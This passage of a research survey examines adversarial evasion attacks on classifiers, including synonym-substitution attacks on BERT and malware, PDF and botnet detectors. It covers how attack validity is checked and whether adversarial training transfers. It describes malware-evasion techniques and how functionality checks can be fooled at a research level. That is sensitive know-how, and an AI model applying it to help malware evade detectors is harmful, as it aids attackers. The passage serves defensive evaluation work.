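| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

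The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every collection, which is strong evidence that the original attack exaggerated BERT's weakness to synonyms. People could still pick out the stricter attack's film reviews, but only 58.8 percent of the time.

The low success rates only roughly measure how often valid attacks succeed. Most of the drop depends on the word-similarity threshold. Without it, the stricter attack's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes rises from 10.6 to 52.9 percent, whereas removing the grammar check raises it only to 11.6. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that people accepted some swaps that fell below these thresholds, so the stricter attack leaves out some valid changes. It also lets some invalid ones through. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution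 Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that its outputs often contain wrong verb forms that the grammar checker misses. The stricter set therefore still contributes to both $m$ and $f$.

Attackers who can rephrase whole sentences have many more options than attackers who can only swap words. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would resist paraphrases that preserve meaning and grammar.

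They also tested the two attacks' search methods under the same rules. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's. With TextFooler's rules for both, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0 percent of the film reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1 percent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 86.6 percent for what seems to be the same TextFooler test.) With the strict rules, the figures were 12.0 and 10.6 percent. GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often under both sets of rules, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. TextFooler had looked stronger because its rules were more lenient.

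The small difference under strict rules suggests that poor search isn't the main reason for the low success rates. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) offers some support for this. People swapping words under validity rules succeeded about as often as the algorithms, in far fewer attempts.

### When an invalid output hides a valid one

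Morris and colleagues enforced their rules during the search. Hauser and colleagues instead estimated how many of the finished attacks were valid. They showed people individual word swaps in context and asked whether each preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24 percent of the swaps scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree". An attack usually swaps several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is. If $q$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that swap $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is about

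$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack with two swaps has about a 6 percent chance of being valid, and one with three has about a 1 percent chance. Across attacks with any number of swaps, the researchers estimate that around 4 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, and between 1 and 4 percent for the four attack methods they studied. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. The researchers admit this is false, but they think the true share is probably even lower.

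The title *BERT is Robust!* claims more than this calculation supports. TextFooler stops at the first output that fools the classifier, so an invalid output shows only that this attempt did not produce a valid attack. A search that rejected the output and continued might find a valid one. With the web domains described earlier, repairing invalid results afterwards undid almost every evasion, but a search that obeyed the rules throughout nearly always succeeded. Hauser and colleagues have other evidence for robustness, including a defence that reduced the success rates of modified versions of the attacks to below 5 percent.

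The estimate also depends on what counts as valid. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label original and altered reviews as positive or negative. They correctly labeled 85.9 percent of the reviews altered by TextFooler and 88.8 percent of the unaltered ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The texts and questions differed from those in the study by Hauser and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other. Most of TextFooler's outputs would work for someone who posts fake negative reviews and needs readers to understand only that the review is negative, but very few would work for someone who needs to preserve every detail of a text.

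### A CatBoost model with scores of 65 and 83

In tests on tabular data, invalid attacks apparently made a classifier look stronger instead. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a tool that combines the results of several attacks into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more robust models. They tried it on a network intrusion detector, a CatBoost model that also consists of decision trees. The detector scored 65 under attacks that followed some rules for tabular data and 83 under attacks that ignored them.

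The score is

$$100 - \frac{w\,T + w\,C + D}{3}.$$

Here $T$ is the percentage of attacked records that get the label the attacker wanted, $C$ is the percentage whose label changes at all, and $D$ is the percentage loss of accuracy. The tool calculates the weight $w$ separately for each attack and then averages the results. The weight depends on how far the altered records are from the originals. Up to a threshold $\tau$, which was about 4 in this test, $w$ is 1. Beyond that, the tool adds a penalty to the distance for invalid categories. If the distance then exceeds the threshold by $e$, the weight is

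$$w = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.9\,e/\tau & \text{if } 0 < e \le \tau,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\tau}{20\,(e - \tau/2)} & \text{if } e > \tau. \end{cases}$$

The unconstrained version of HopSkipJump changed the labels of 81.8 percent of the records, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 into fields that must be 0 or 1. Its distance was about 147, which gives a weight of about 0.0014, so the tool counted 0.12 percent instead of 81.8. In effect, the tool treated the attack as a failure, which raises the score. The loss of accuracy $D$ has no such weight, so the invalid records still counted in full in that third of the formula.

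Recalculating the score from the published results separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the choice of attacks. Both groups of attacks included HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack and ZOO. The constrained group also included A2PM, which had no counterpart in the other group.

| Attacks | Score with the weights | Score without the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three attacks, no rules | 83 | about 45 |
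| The same three, with rules | about 82 | about 82 |
| The same three with rules, plus A2PM | 65 | about 65 |

Without the weights, the invalid attacks make the model look much weaker, with a score of 45 instead of 82. With the weights, the same three attacks give almost the same score whether or not they obey the rules. The published gap between 65 and 83 therefore comes from the scoring rule and from including A2PM in only one group, so it doesn't show that invalid attacks are weaker.

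The model does seem vulnerable. A2PM reduced its accuracy from 99.3 to 11.3 percent while following the specified rules, whereas the most damaging unconstrained attack left it at 18.8 percent. The average score obscures this because it includes ZOO, which found no evasions in either group. Silva and colleagues also report a worst-case score based on the most effective attack for each measure, which was 13 with rules and 73 without. They warn that the score of 83 is an example of how a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks, and should not be treated as an absolute measure of robustness. But the rules cover only categories and whole numbers, so some of the records A2PM produced might still be impossible in real traffic.

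### Counting invalid outputs

Suppose a tester attacks 100 inputs. The classifier mislabels 60 of the altered inputs, but only 20 of those are valid. The attack's success rate depends on how the tester treats the 40 invalid ones.

| Treatment of the 40 invalid outputs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 20 / 100 | 20% |
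| Drop them | 20 / (100 − 40) | 33% |

(The share of mislabelled outputs that are valid is also 20 out of 60, but only by coincidence. If the classifier had mislabelled 50 outputs, 20 of them valid, that share would be 40 percent and the success rate after dropping the invalid ones would be 29 percent.)

The attack changed the classifier's verdict on 60 percent of inputs, but produced a usable result for only 20 percent. At least 20 percent of inputs therefore have a valid evasion. The true share may be higher, because a longer search might find valid evasions for some of the 40 percent where the attack found only unusable ones. If the search tried every allowed change, and the allowed changes included every realistic one, the true share is between 20 and 60 percent. Otherwise, it may be above 60 percent.

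Dropping the invalid outputs is hardest to defend, because it assumes that the attack would have succeeded at the same rate on the dropped inputs as on the rest, although the classifier has already mislabelled a version of each one. It can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose the same attack gets 90 wrong labels from a second classifier, 10 of them on valid outputs. The second classifier has fewer valid evasions than the first, 10 instead of 20, but dropping its 80 invalid outputs leaves only 20 inputs, so the attack's success rate is 50 percent, compared with 33 percent against the first.

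Counting invalid outputs as failures can make a classifier look strong when the attack is faulty, as the broken Android software would have done for Drebin. A better response is to rerun the search on the inputs that produced invalid outputs, this time with the rules enforced. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes a procedure that runs three attacks in order of how much computation they need and checks their outputs against the rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses a version in which a fast attack repairs the record after every step, and then MoEvA2, a slower genetic search, runs.

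To interpret a robustness figure, readers need to know which changes the attack could make, what counted as valid, and whether the tester checked validity during the search or only afterwards. They also need to know the search method and its budget, since the XGBoost model's index ranged from 0.362 to 0.980 depending on the attack. The starting inputs matter too, because 263 of the 1,000 records in the CatBoost test were already labelled harmless, and an intruder has little to gain from changing those labels.

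*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that attacks are hard to compare because some researchers report the success rate at a fixed distance and others report the median size of the perturbation. Plotting accuracy against distance avoids choosing a single limit, but every point on the curve still depends on how the tester counts invalid outputs. If testers reported the number of attempts, mislabelled outputs and valid mislabelled outputs, readers could calculate all three success rates.

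## How well validity can be checked

A count of valid evasions is only as reliable as the method for deciding which ones are valid. If that method makes many mistakes, counting only realistic attacks may replace one misleading number with another. Programs are hard to check even in theory, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

Suppose a procedure could always tell whether an altered piece of malware does the same harm as the original. For any program P, someone could then make a second version of the malware that runs P in isolation before doing everything the original does. If P eventually stops, the second version does the same harm, only later. If P runs for ever, the second version never gets to the harm. Comparing the two versions would therefore show whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this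 out for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist. *Tarallo* (Digregorio and colleagues, 2025) gives this "halting problem" as the reason it can't formally prove that its altered Windows malware behaves like the original.

The proof still allows certainty about a particular edit, such as one to a part of the file that the program never reads. That is less useful for checking an attack that can rewrite anything. *LLMalMorph* (2025), a study in which language models rewrite malware, instead accepts a similarity score of at least 0.96, a threshold that the researchers chose after comparing sandbox reports of originals and variants.

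Most testers choose edits that should not change what the file does, run some tests on the altered file, or compare its recorded behaviour with the original's. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a check must establish that the altered file keeps a valid format, still runs, and still does its harm. Many published checks establish only the first or the first two.

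### Edits that should be safe by design

*RAMP* (2026) studies attackers who plant altered programs in a detector's training data. The researchers confirmed that 1,000 files for each type of change still had a readable Windows format, but they saw no need to run any of them because every edit was of a kind that preserves function.

*PhantomCall* (2026) gives a reason to run altered malware even when the changes are not expected to break it. Its attack adds small functions that execute but leave the program's data untouched, so the altered malware should work every time. The researchers ran 1,706 altered files that had evaded one of three detectors, and 147 of them (8.6 percent) failed a comparison with the original. The reasoning about the functions themselves was sound, but adding them moved data that some malware keeps at the end of its own file and reads from a fixed position. This was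 the main cause of failure for two of the detectors.

How often a single edit changes a program's behaviour depends heavily on the tool that makes it. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) applied one change at a time to 100 harmless Windows programs, with their own tool, AMG, and with three published ones. The table shows how many of the 100 behaved as before in a sandbox. A dash means the tool doesn't offer the change.

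| Change | gym-malware | Pesidious | MAB-Malware | AMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add bytes at the end | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Rename a section | 89 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Remove the certificate | 22 | – | 90 | 91 |
| Add a new section | 4 | 85 | 75 | 98 |
| Add an import | 20 | 42 | – | 66 |

Adding a section is nominally the same edit in all four tools, but 98 programs still worked after one tool made it and only 4 after another. Kozák and colleagues designed both the test and the winning tool, which calls for some caution, but that can't explain a gap of 94 programs.

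These figures are also for single changes, while the trained attacker could make up to 50 changes to one file. If each change leaves 98 percent of programs working and the failures are independent, only about 82 percent still work after ten changes. Testing each change in advance is much quicker than testing every finished file, but it can't show how changes interact.

### Installing, running and behaving as before

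Scano and colleagues, who found many broken apps when they reran an older Android attack, compared three levels of testing. The weakest checks only whether the altered app can be built and installed. The next checks whether it runs without fatal errors. The strictest records which security-related system functions each app calls and requires the altered app to call every one that the original did.

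| Attack | Builds and installs | Runs without fatal errors | Makes the original's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

ADE is a 2020 attack that adds or disguises individual components. The first row covers apps that its creators had published. A tester who stopped at installation would have counted all of these apps as valid, but only 16 percent of those tested further passed the last check.

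The strict check has weaknesses too. Scano and colleagues compared one run of each version of an app, giving each pair four minutes on a real phone while a program pressed buttons in a fixed order to keep the runs alike. If the original makes a call only when a server happens to reply, a working copy can fail the check, so some of the failures may not be real.

Broken apps can also pass, because any test follows only some of the paths through a program and may never trigger the behaviour that the alteration broke. Malware might act only on certain dates, or only on phones with a particular banking app. Twenty such yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations, and a four-minute test covers very few of them.

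*Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (2022), a survey, found that most attacks were presented without any evaluation of whether the modified apps still worked, and that researchers had not agreed on how many apps to test. Researchers who do test often use small samples. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) reports running 50 pairs of apps in an emulator and seeing no differences. Even if all 50 verdicts are right, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

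A failure rate also needs a baseline, since some malware doesn't work even before it is modified. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), 90 percent of the unaltered malicious apps passed the function test. More than 80 percent still passed after several of the attacks, so the attacks themselves may have broken fewer than one app in ten. *PAD* (2023) chose 100 apps at random from each of two datasets and could install only 89 and 86 of them on an emulator. In *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020), all 6,037 files still worked after the attack, but the researchers had already excluded more than 90 percent of their original malware as non-functional.

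### Comparing runs that differ anyway

Sandbox comparisons are complicated because a program doesn't always do the same thing each time it runs. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) assumes that it does. Apart from the calls that the attack added, the altered program had to make the same system calls as the original, in the same order and with the same results. All 18,000 altered samples passed.

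That is hard to reconcile with what Digregorio and colleagues observed when they ran unaltered malware repeatedly. Its calls changed from run to run with the state of the network, the timing of parallel tasks and the other programs on the machine. Some malware also waits before acting or randomizes its next action.

The researchers ran the original and altered versions of each program five times each. They checked whether all the behaviour common to the original's five runs appeared in at least one run of the altered version. By this test, 89 percent of the altered programs kept their function. The researchers call this a lower bound because natural variation between runs may account for some of the failures.

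But the method can also err in the other direction, by passing altered malware that no longer works. Suppose the original malware contacts its controller in 80 percent of runs. The chance that it does so in all five is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, so about two times in three the contact is not counted as common behaviour, and nobody checks whether the altered version still makes it. The altered version's runs are also pooled, so a program that crashes in four of them and finishes the fifth can pass. The true share could therefore be above or below 89 percent.

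*PhantomCall* describes a different solution. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists of system calls from two runs, the distance between them is

$$d(a,b) = \frac{\text{Lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where Lev is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. The researchers ran each original twice and measured how far it differed from itself. They then set the threshold so that 99.5 percent of originals fell below it. An altered program passes if its distance from the original's first run is also below the threshold. Between 86 and 97 percent passed, depending on the detector and its settings.

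This allows for variation, but a group of about 300 programs shares one threshold, and the one or two most erratic programs largely determine it. If those differ by 0.4 between runs, a steady program could lose a third of its calls and still pass. Like pixel distance, this distance also has the flaw of giving every change the same weight. Suppose a program makes 1,000 calls, of which 20 encrypt the victim's files. Removing those 20 would make the malware harmless but produce a distance of only 0.02.

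Malware that detects it is being observed may do nothing, and two idle runs match perfectly. To avoid such matches, *PhantomCall* tests only malware whose original made at least 20 calls in both runs. Kozák and colleagues instead use harmless programs, which don't hide their behaviour. They run each version three times and require at least 95 percent agreement on two of three kinds of record. Scano and colleagues use a real phone because much modern malware recognises emulators. All three precautions are sensible, but the first two exclude the malware most likely to hide its behaviour, and nobody knows whether it still works after editing as often as other malware does.

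### Automatic checks on altered text

Tests of altered text have to measure meaning or fluency directly, because a sentence, unlike a program, can't be run to see whether it still works. Attack programs commonly use one or more of three automatic checks.

The first compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent sentences. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for the original and the altered sentence, their similarity is

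$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tester sets a minimum and rejects anything below it. The weakness is that networks learn these lists largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "cheap" and "expensive" appear in much the same contexts. Two sentences can score as similar because they share a topic, even if one contradicts the other.

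A grammar checker looks for patterns that break its rules. A likelihood check uses a language model, which estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. The score for a text of $n$ words is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

and a low score means that the wording is unusual. Neither of these checks needs the original text, and neither measures whether the meaning has survived. "The soup was disgusting" is as grammatical as "The soup was delicious", and probably not much less likely.

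### What 378 people made of altered reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy compared nine attacks that replace words, including TextFooler, by asking 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. They used the attacks to fool classifiers of film and business reviews. Of the participants, 178 answered advertisements and the rest came from a paid survey platform. About a third were native or bilingual speakers of English.

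Each participant first read five altered and five original reviews, one at a time, never both versions of the same review. For each, they said whether it was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4, and whether they thought a computer had altered it. If they did, they marked the words they thought had been changed. They then read four new altered texts, were told how many words had been changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many words. Finally, they saw these four texts beside the originals and rated how well each one kept the original's meaning, again from 1 to 4.

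| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Clarity, read alone | Meaning kept, beside original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

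Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from the first column that people would put 28 percent of the altered texts in a different class. But people also mislabelled 11 percent of the unaltered texts, so the attacks seem to account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

The suspicion rates are probably higher than they would be outside the study. The questionnaire began by explaining what computer-altered text was, and participants then suspected one unaltered review in five. Someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant isn't looking for replaced words. Participants found 45 percent of the changed words in texts they suspected, and 52 percent when they knew how many to look for. Some of these were lucky guesses, since up to 40 percent of the words in a text had changed.

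The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right label, though texts with more changes were less clear and made readers more suspicious. Limiting the number of changes would therefore have done little to keep these reviews valid.

The grammar checker's results did not match people's judgement either. It found errors in 17.7 percent of the altered texts, while people reading them alone reported errors in 38.9 percent. This doesn't prove that the checker missed real errors, because people may call any odd wording ungrammatical. But as the number of changed words rose, the checker found more errors and people reported fewer.

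CLARE and BAE show how a fluency check can mislead. Both use a language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. Of the nine attacks, CLARE produced the second clearest reviews, and people who saw the originals found new grammar errors in 16.4 percent of them, the lowest share for any attack. Yet people identified the original opinion in these reviews little more often than they would have by guessing. Many of the reviews apparently read well because they had become ordinary reviews with a different opinion.

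### The reader and the rater

Judging a message on its own is a different task from comparing it with an earlier version. People who read reviews altered by TextFooler on their own could usually still tell praise from complaint, but people who saw them beside the originals rated them only 2.47 out of 4 for keeping their meaning.

A spammer only has to convince the person who reads the message. If the altered message sells different pills at a different price, a rater would mark the meaning as changed, but the sale may suit the spammer equally well. A message can also keep its meaning and still fail because it looks like a fraud. A useful test would show people only the altered message and ask what it offers, whether they trust it and what they would do next.

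A language model could answer such questions far more cheaply than 378 people, but showing it both the original and the altered version makes it a rater, which is the wrong role for judging spam. It may also misread the altered words that fooled the classifier, especially if both learned from similar text.

Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of such a judge. If people consider 85 of 100 altered texts valid, a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them 85 percent of the time but catches no invalid text. Testers need to know separately how many of the 85 valid texts it accepts and how many of the 15 invalid ones it rejects.

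### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

A check that makes mistakes can still improve a measurement a great deal. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 evasions, half of them invalid, and a check rejects 80 percent of the invalid ones and 5 percent of the valid ones. That leaves 475 valid evasions and 100 invalid ones, raising the valid share from 50 to 83 percent. In the Android results, an error of ten percentage points in the strictest check would not change the finding that far more of DroidBreaker's apps work (92 percent) than ADE's (16 percent). But it would make a comparison between 89 and 93 percent meaningless, particularly if the two figures came from different tests.

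A check's mistakes are more dangerous when the attack uses the check during its search. Suppose the search finds 200 invalid evasions of one input, and the check wrongly accepts 2 percent of invalid candidates. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98 percent. The search then stops and reports that invalid evasion as a valid attack. A check that is accurate on an ordinary sample can therefore fail almost every time against a search that tries many candidates. Testers can reduce this risk by applying a second, different check only to the finished results.

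A check can also give false assurance by being too easy to pass, as the installation test was for ADE. To find out, a tester has to try the check on cases with known answers. For malware, the tester could run unaltered programs several times to see how often the check rejects a program for differing from itself. The 99.5 percent threshold in *PhantomCall* already limits this error. The tester could then remove the harmful function from some of the programs, leave the rest of their activity in place, and count how many of them the check still accepts. Some of the removed functions should be ones that run only occasionally, because comparisons of a few short runs are most likely to miss their absence.

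The same test works for text. The tester would mix unaltered messages with versions in which someone had deliberately reversed or removed the offer, and ask people who had seen no other version what each message was selling. Comparing their answers with the decisions of an embedding threshold or a language model would show how many ruined adverts it accepts and how many working ones it rejects.

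## Whether training on unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones

Adversarial training needs many attacked inputs, and realistic attacks produce them slowly because each object must be built and checked. At the speeds Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, AIMED, a genetic search that edits Windows programs and runs each version in a sandbox, takes about 19 hours to alter the 1,500 malware files they trained on. PGD, which alters lists of features instead of the files themselves, takes about three seconds. If training on the altered lists protected a detector equally well, testers would need working files only for the final test.

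The lists would be enough if they covered every realistic change and training taught the detector to classify them all correctly. Neither condition usually holds, so protection depends on how much of what a detector learns from one kind of attack carries over to another.

Training on impossible examples can also do harm. Suppose an attack on the six-word spam filter deletes "pills" and "free" and adds "meeting". The resulting features match those of an ordinary work email, so training the filter to label them as spam teaches it to block work emails.

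### Retraining four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues compared training on unrealistic attacks with training on realistic ones, using four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, use a file's structure. Each of their features records whether the file contains a particular path, a chain of references from the file's root to an object such as a script. The third, PDFRate, uses content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. The fourth is a version of PDFRate that records only whether each of these values is zero.

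The training works in rounds. The researchers attack malicious files from the training data, add the results with the label "malicious", retrain the detector and attack it again. They stop when the attack finds nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds. One version of the training used EvadeML, the genetic search that alters PDF files and checks them in a sandbox. The other changed the features directly, looking for

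$$\min_{x}\ f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2,$$

where $x_M$ is the list of features of the original malicious file, $f$ is the detector's score (low means harmless) and $\lambda$ is the price of changing features. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, keeps going until no single change helps, and repeats this from several starting points.

The researchers then ran EvadeML on 100 new malicious files. The table shows the percentage of files for which EvadeML failed to find a working evasion. The third column of results is for training in which the attack could not change certain features, a restriction the next part explains.

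| Detector | No retraining | Trained on feature lists | Trained on feature lists, some features fixed | Trained on working files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate (content) | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on feature lists was a good substitute for training on working files with PDFRate, but a mediocre one with the two structural detectors. Discarding the exact counts protected PDFRate as well as any retraining did, which Tong and colleagues call one of their great surprises. This may be because an attacker can easily change how often a keyword occurs, but can't easily remove the last occurrence of one that the malware needs.

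Training on feature lists made detectors less accurate on files that nobody had attacked. Hidost, for example, caught noticeably less ordinary malware when its false alarm rate had to stay below 1 percent. Training on working files did not have this effect. One would expect this difference if some of the altered lists resembled those of harmless files, as in the spam example.

### Features that the malware can't do without

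A malicious PDF often depends on a script, so if an attack marks the script feature as absent, the resulting feature values describe a harmless file. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function. Their definition covers only features recorded as present or absent, so the table has no entry for the version of PDFRate that uses measured values.

To find conserved features, they took malicious files apart:

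1. Delete one object from the file, rebuild the file and run it in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappears, the object's path may be conserved.
2. Put the object back, but replace its contents with an object from a harmless file. If the behaviour disappears again, the path is conserved for that file.
3. Repeat this for other malicious files and combine the results. Drop a path, along with any that depend on it, if the number of files that can do without it is at least three times the number that need it.

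The threshold of three favours keeping a feature. A path that 10 files need is removed from the list only if at least 30 others can do without it.

This left 8 conserved features of SL2013's 6,087, 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of the 135 in the simplified PDFRate. Some of them refer to scripts or to actions that run when the file opens. Others, such as the path to the document's pages, also occur in harmless files. Ordinary statistics would not have found them. When the researchers trained a linear classifier to pick the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three of those were conserved, and all eight conserved features were included only once the classifier used 510 features. Many features that separate malware from harmless files reflect only the habits of malware authors, such as leaving out the author's name, and an attacker can change those freely.

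A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it was a poor detector. At a setting where it flagged 4 percent of harmless files, it missed 11 percent of malicious ones. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features in the detector and put the conserved ones into the attack instead, with the extra rule

$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every conserved feature } i.$$

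Training on this restricted attack raised SL2013's result from 62 to 87 percent and Hidost's from 70 to 100 percent. It also removed much of the damage to performance on ordinary files. The equivalent in the spam example would be to forbid the attack from deleting "pills".

The list of fixed features doesn't have to be complete, but its contents can matter a great deal. Fixing only the features that mention scripts, which an expert might choose by hand, raised SL2013 to 100 percent, but Hidost reached only 53 percent, less than with no features fixed. The researchers can't fully explain the difference. Fixing features also leaves many impossible files in the training set, because the other features can still change independently of one another. For these detectors, preserving the malware's essential parts seems to have mattered more than making every training example possible.

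### Training on one realistic attack

Detectors trained on working files got their high scores when tested with the same attack used to train them. Tong and colleagues also tried five other attacks. The detectors trained on EvadeML still did well against Mimicry, which makes a malicious file resemble a harmless one, but they often did much worse against the other four.

Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML missed every example from MalGAN, which uses neural networks to choose features to add. The same detectors trained on feature lists with the conserved features fixed caught every MalGAN example. Mimicry+, a stronger version of Mimicry, imitates the harmless files that the detector is most confident about. It usually evaded the PDFRate detector trained on EvadeML, but not the versions trained on feature lists. Reverse Mimicry, which puts a malicious script into a harmless file, also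 evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML.

The last attack exploited a fault in the code that computes PDFRate's features. The PDF standard allows a name to be written in more than one way, and the code recognised only the usual one. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, because the code missed those features even though the script was still there. PDFRate trained on EvadeML caught 30 percent, while PDFRate trained on feature lists caught 100 percent, or 98 percent for the simplified version with conserved features fixed. So the training helped even against an attack that broke its central assumption.

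The MalGAN test gave the starkest result but was the least realistic, because Tong and colleagues did not build the files. They argue that the files could be built, since the attack only adds features and a PDF can hold extra objects. That is plausible for the structural detectors, although earlier experience with Android apps suggests that added objects may have side effects.

Training on EvadeML may also have carried over so badly simply because it started from so few files. To save time, the researchers ran EvadeML on only 40 of the malicious training files, whereas the method they describe for feature lists attacks all 5,586. The detectors trained on feature lists therefore probably had far more varied examples to learn from. A realistic attack with thousands of starting files might have done better, but it would have taken much longer, and the main reason for using feature lists is that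 they require less computation.

### Reviews, botnets and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues studied the same question in three fields, using the same number of attacked examples for each kind of training. They first checked how realistic the attacks were.

For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes letters in important words, and the realistic ones were TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms. A proofreading program's corrections undid 87.4 percent of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3 percent of TextFooler's. For botnet traffic, none of the PGD examples obeyed the rules that relate the features to each other, while all of those from FENCE did. For Windows malware, the share of examples that obeyed the rules was 0 percent for PGD, 2 percent for the genetic attack MoEvA2 with its rules turned off, and 100 percent for both AIMED and MoEvA2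 with its rules on. But only AIMED produced actual programs, so the researchers count the others as unrealistic.

These labels are not clear-cut, and for text and botnets the study compares more realistic attacks with less realistic ones. People judged that many of TextFooler's supposed synonyms changed the meaning, while misspellings like DeepWordBug's can be useful to a spammer. The proofreading test shows that a defender could undo DeepWordBug's changes, but it doesn't show whether an attacker would make them. The FENCE examples are feature lists that obey the rules, but nobody sent the traffic they describe.

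The text classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on film reviews, tweets and news articles. Training used ordinary examples for one round and then attacked examples for four more. The table gives its robust accuracy in percent.

| Texts and test attack | No attacks in training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
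| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Tweets, TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Tweets, PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News, TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| News, PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |

Training on misspellings produced between 12 and 56 percent of the improvement that training on synonyms did, depending on the row of the table. Extending the training on misspellings to 20 rounds did not close the gap. Training on TextFooler also helped against PWWS, but both attacks swap synonyms, so this was an easier test of transfer than the PDF detectors faced. Even the best of these classifiers got more than half of the attacked texts wrong.

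The botnet detectors gave the opposite result. On traffic from the Neris botnet, FENCE always evaded the ordinary detector but never evaded the one trained on PGD's impossible examples, so training on FENCE itself could do no better. On two other botnets, either kind of training raised robust accuracy to 100 percent, from 84.85 percent for Rbot and 70.84 percent for Virut.

Training on unrealistic attacks also reduced ordinary performance less. One measure of that performance is the chance that a detector scores a random piece of botnet traffic higher than a random piece of normal traffic, which would be 50 percent for guessing. For Virut, it was 79.96 percent before adversarial training, 78.75 percent after training on PGD and 71.91 percent after training on FENCE. For Rbot, it started at only 63.52 percent, so few people would want that detector even with perfect robustness. The perfect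 scores also come from tests against one attack, which follows gradients within a fixed distance limit, and a different search might still find evasions.

With Windows malware, only the working files helped. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary files | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 90.60% | 76.25% |
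| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The gain from PGD is about six of the roughly 1,069 test files, too few to be meaningful. Obeying the rules made no difference either. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change the result. A small trial is a sensible way to decide whether to continue with unrealistic examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and conclude that examples which don't help on a small scale will never help, whatever the budget, but "never" is too strong because their evidence covers only a fourfold increase.

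### Why PGD helped with botnets and not with malware

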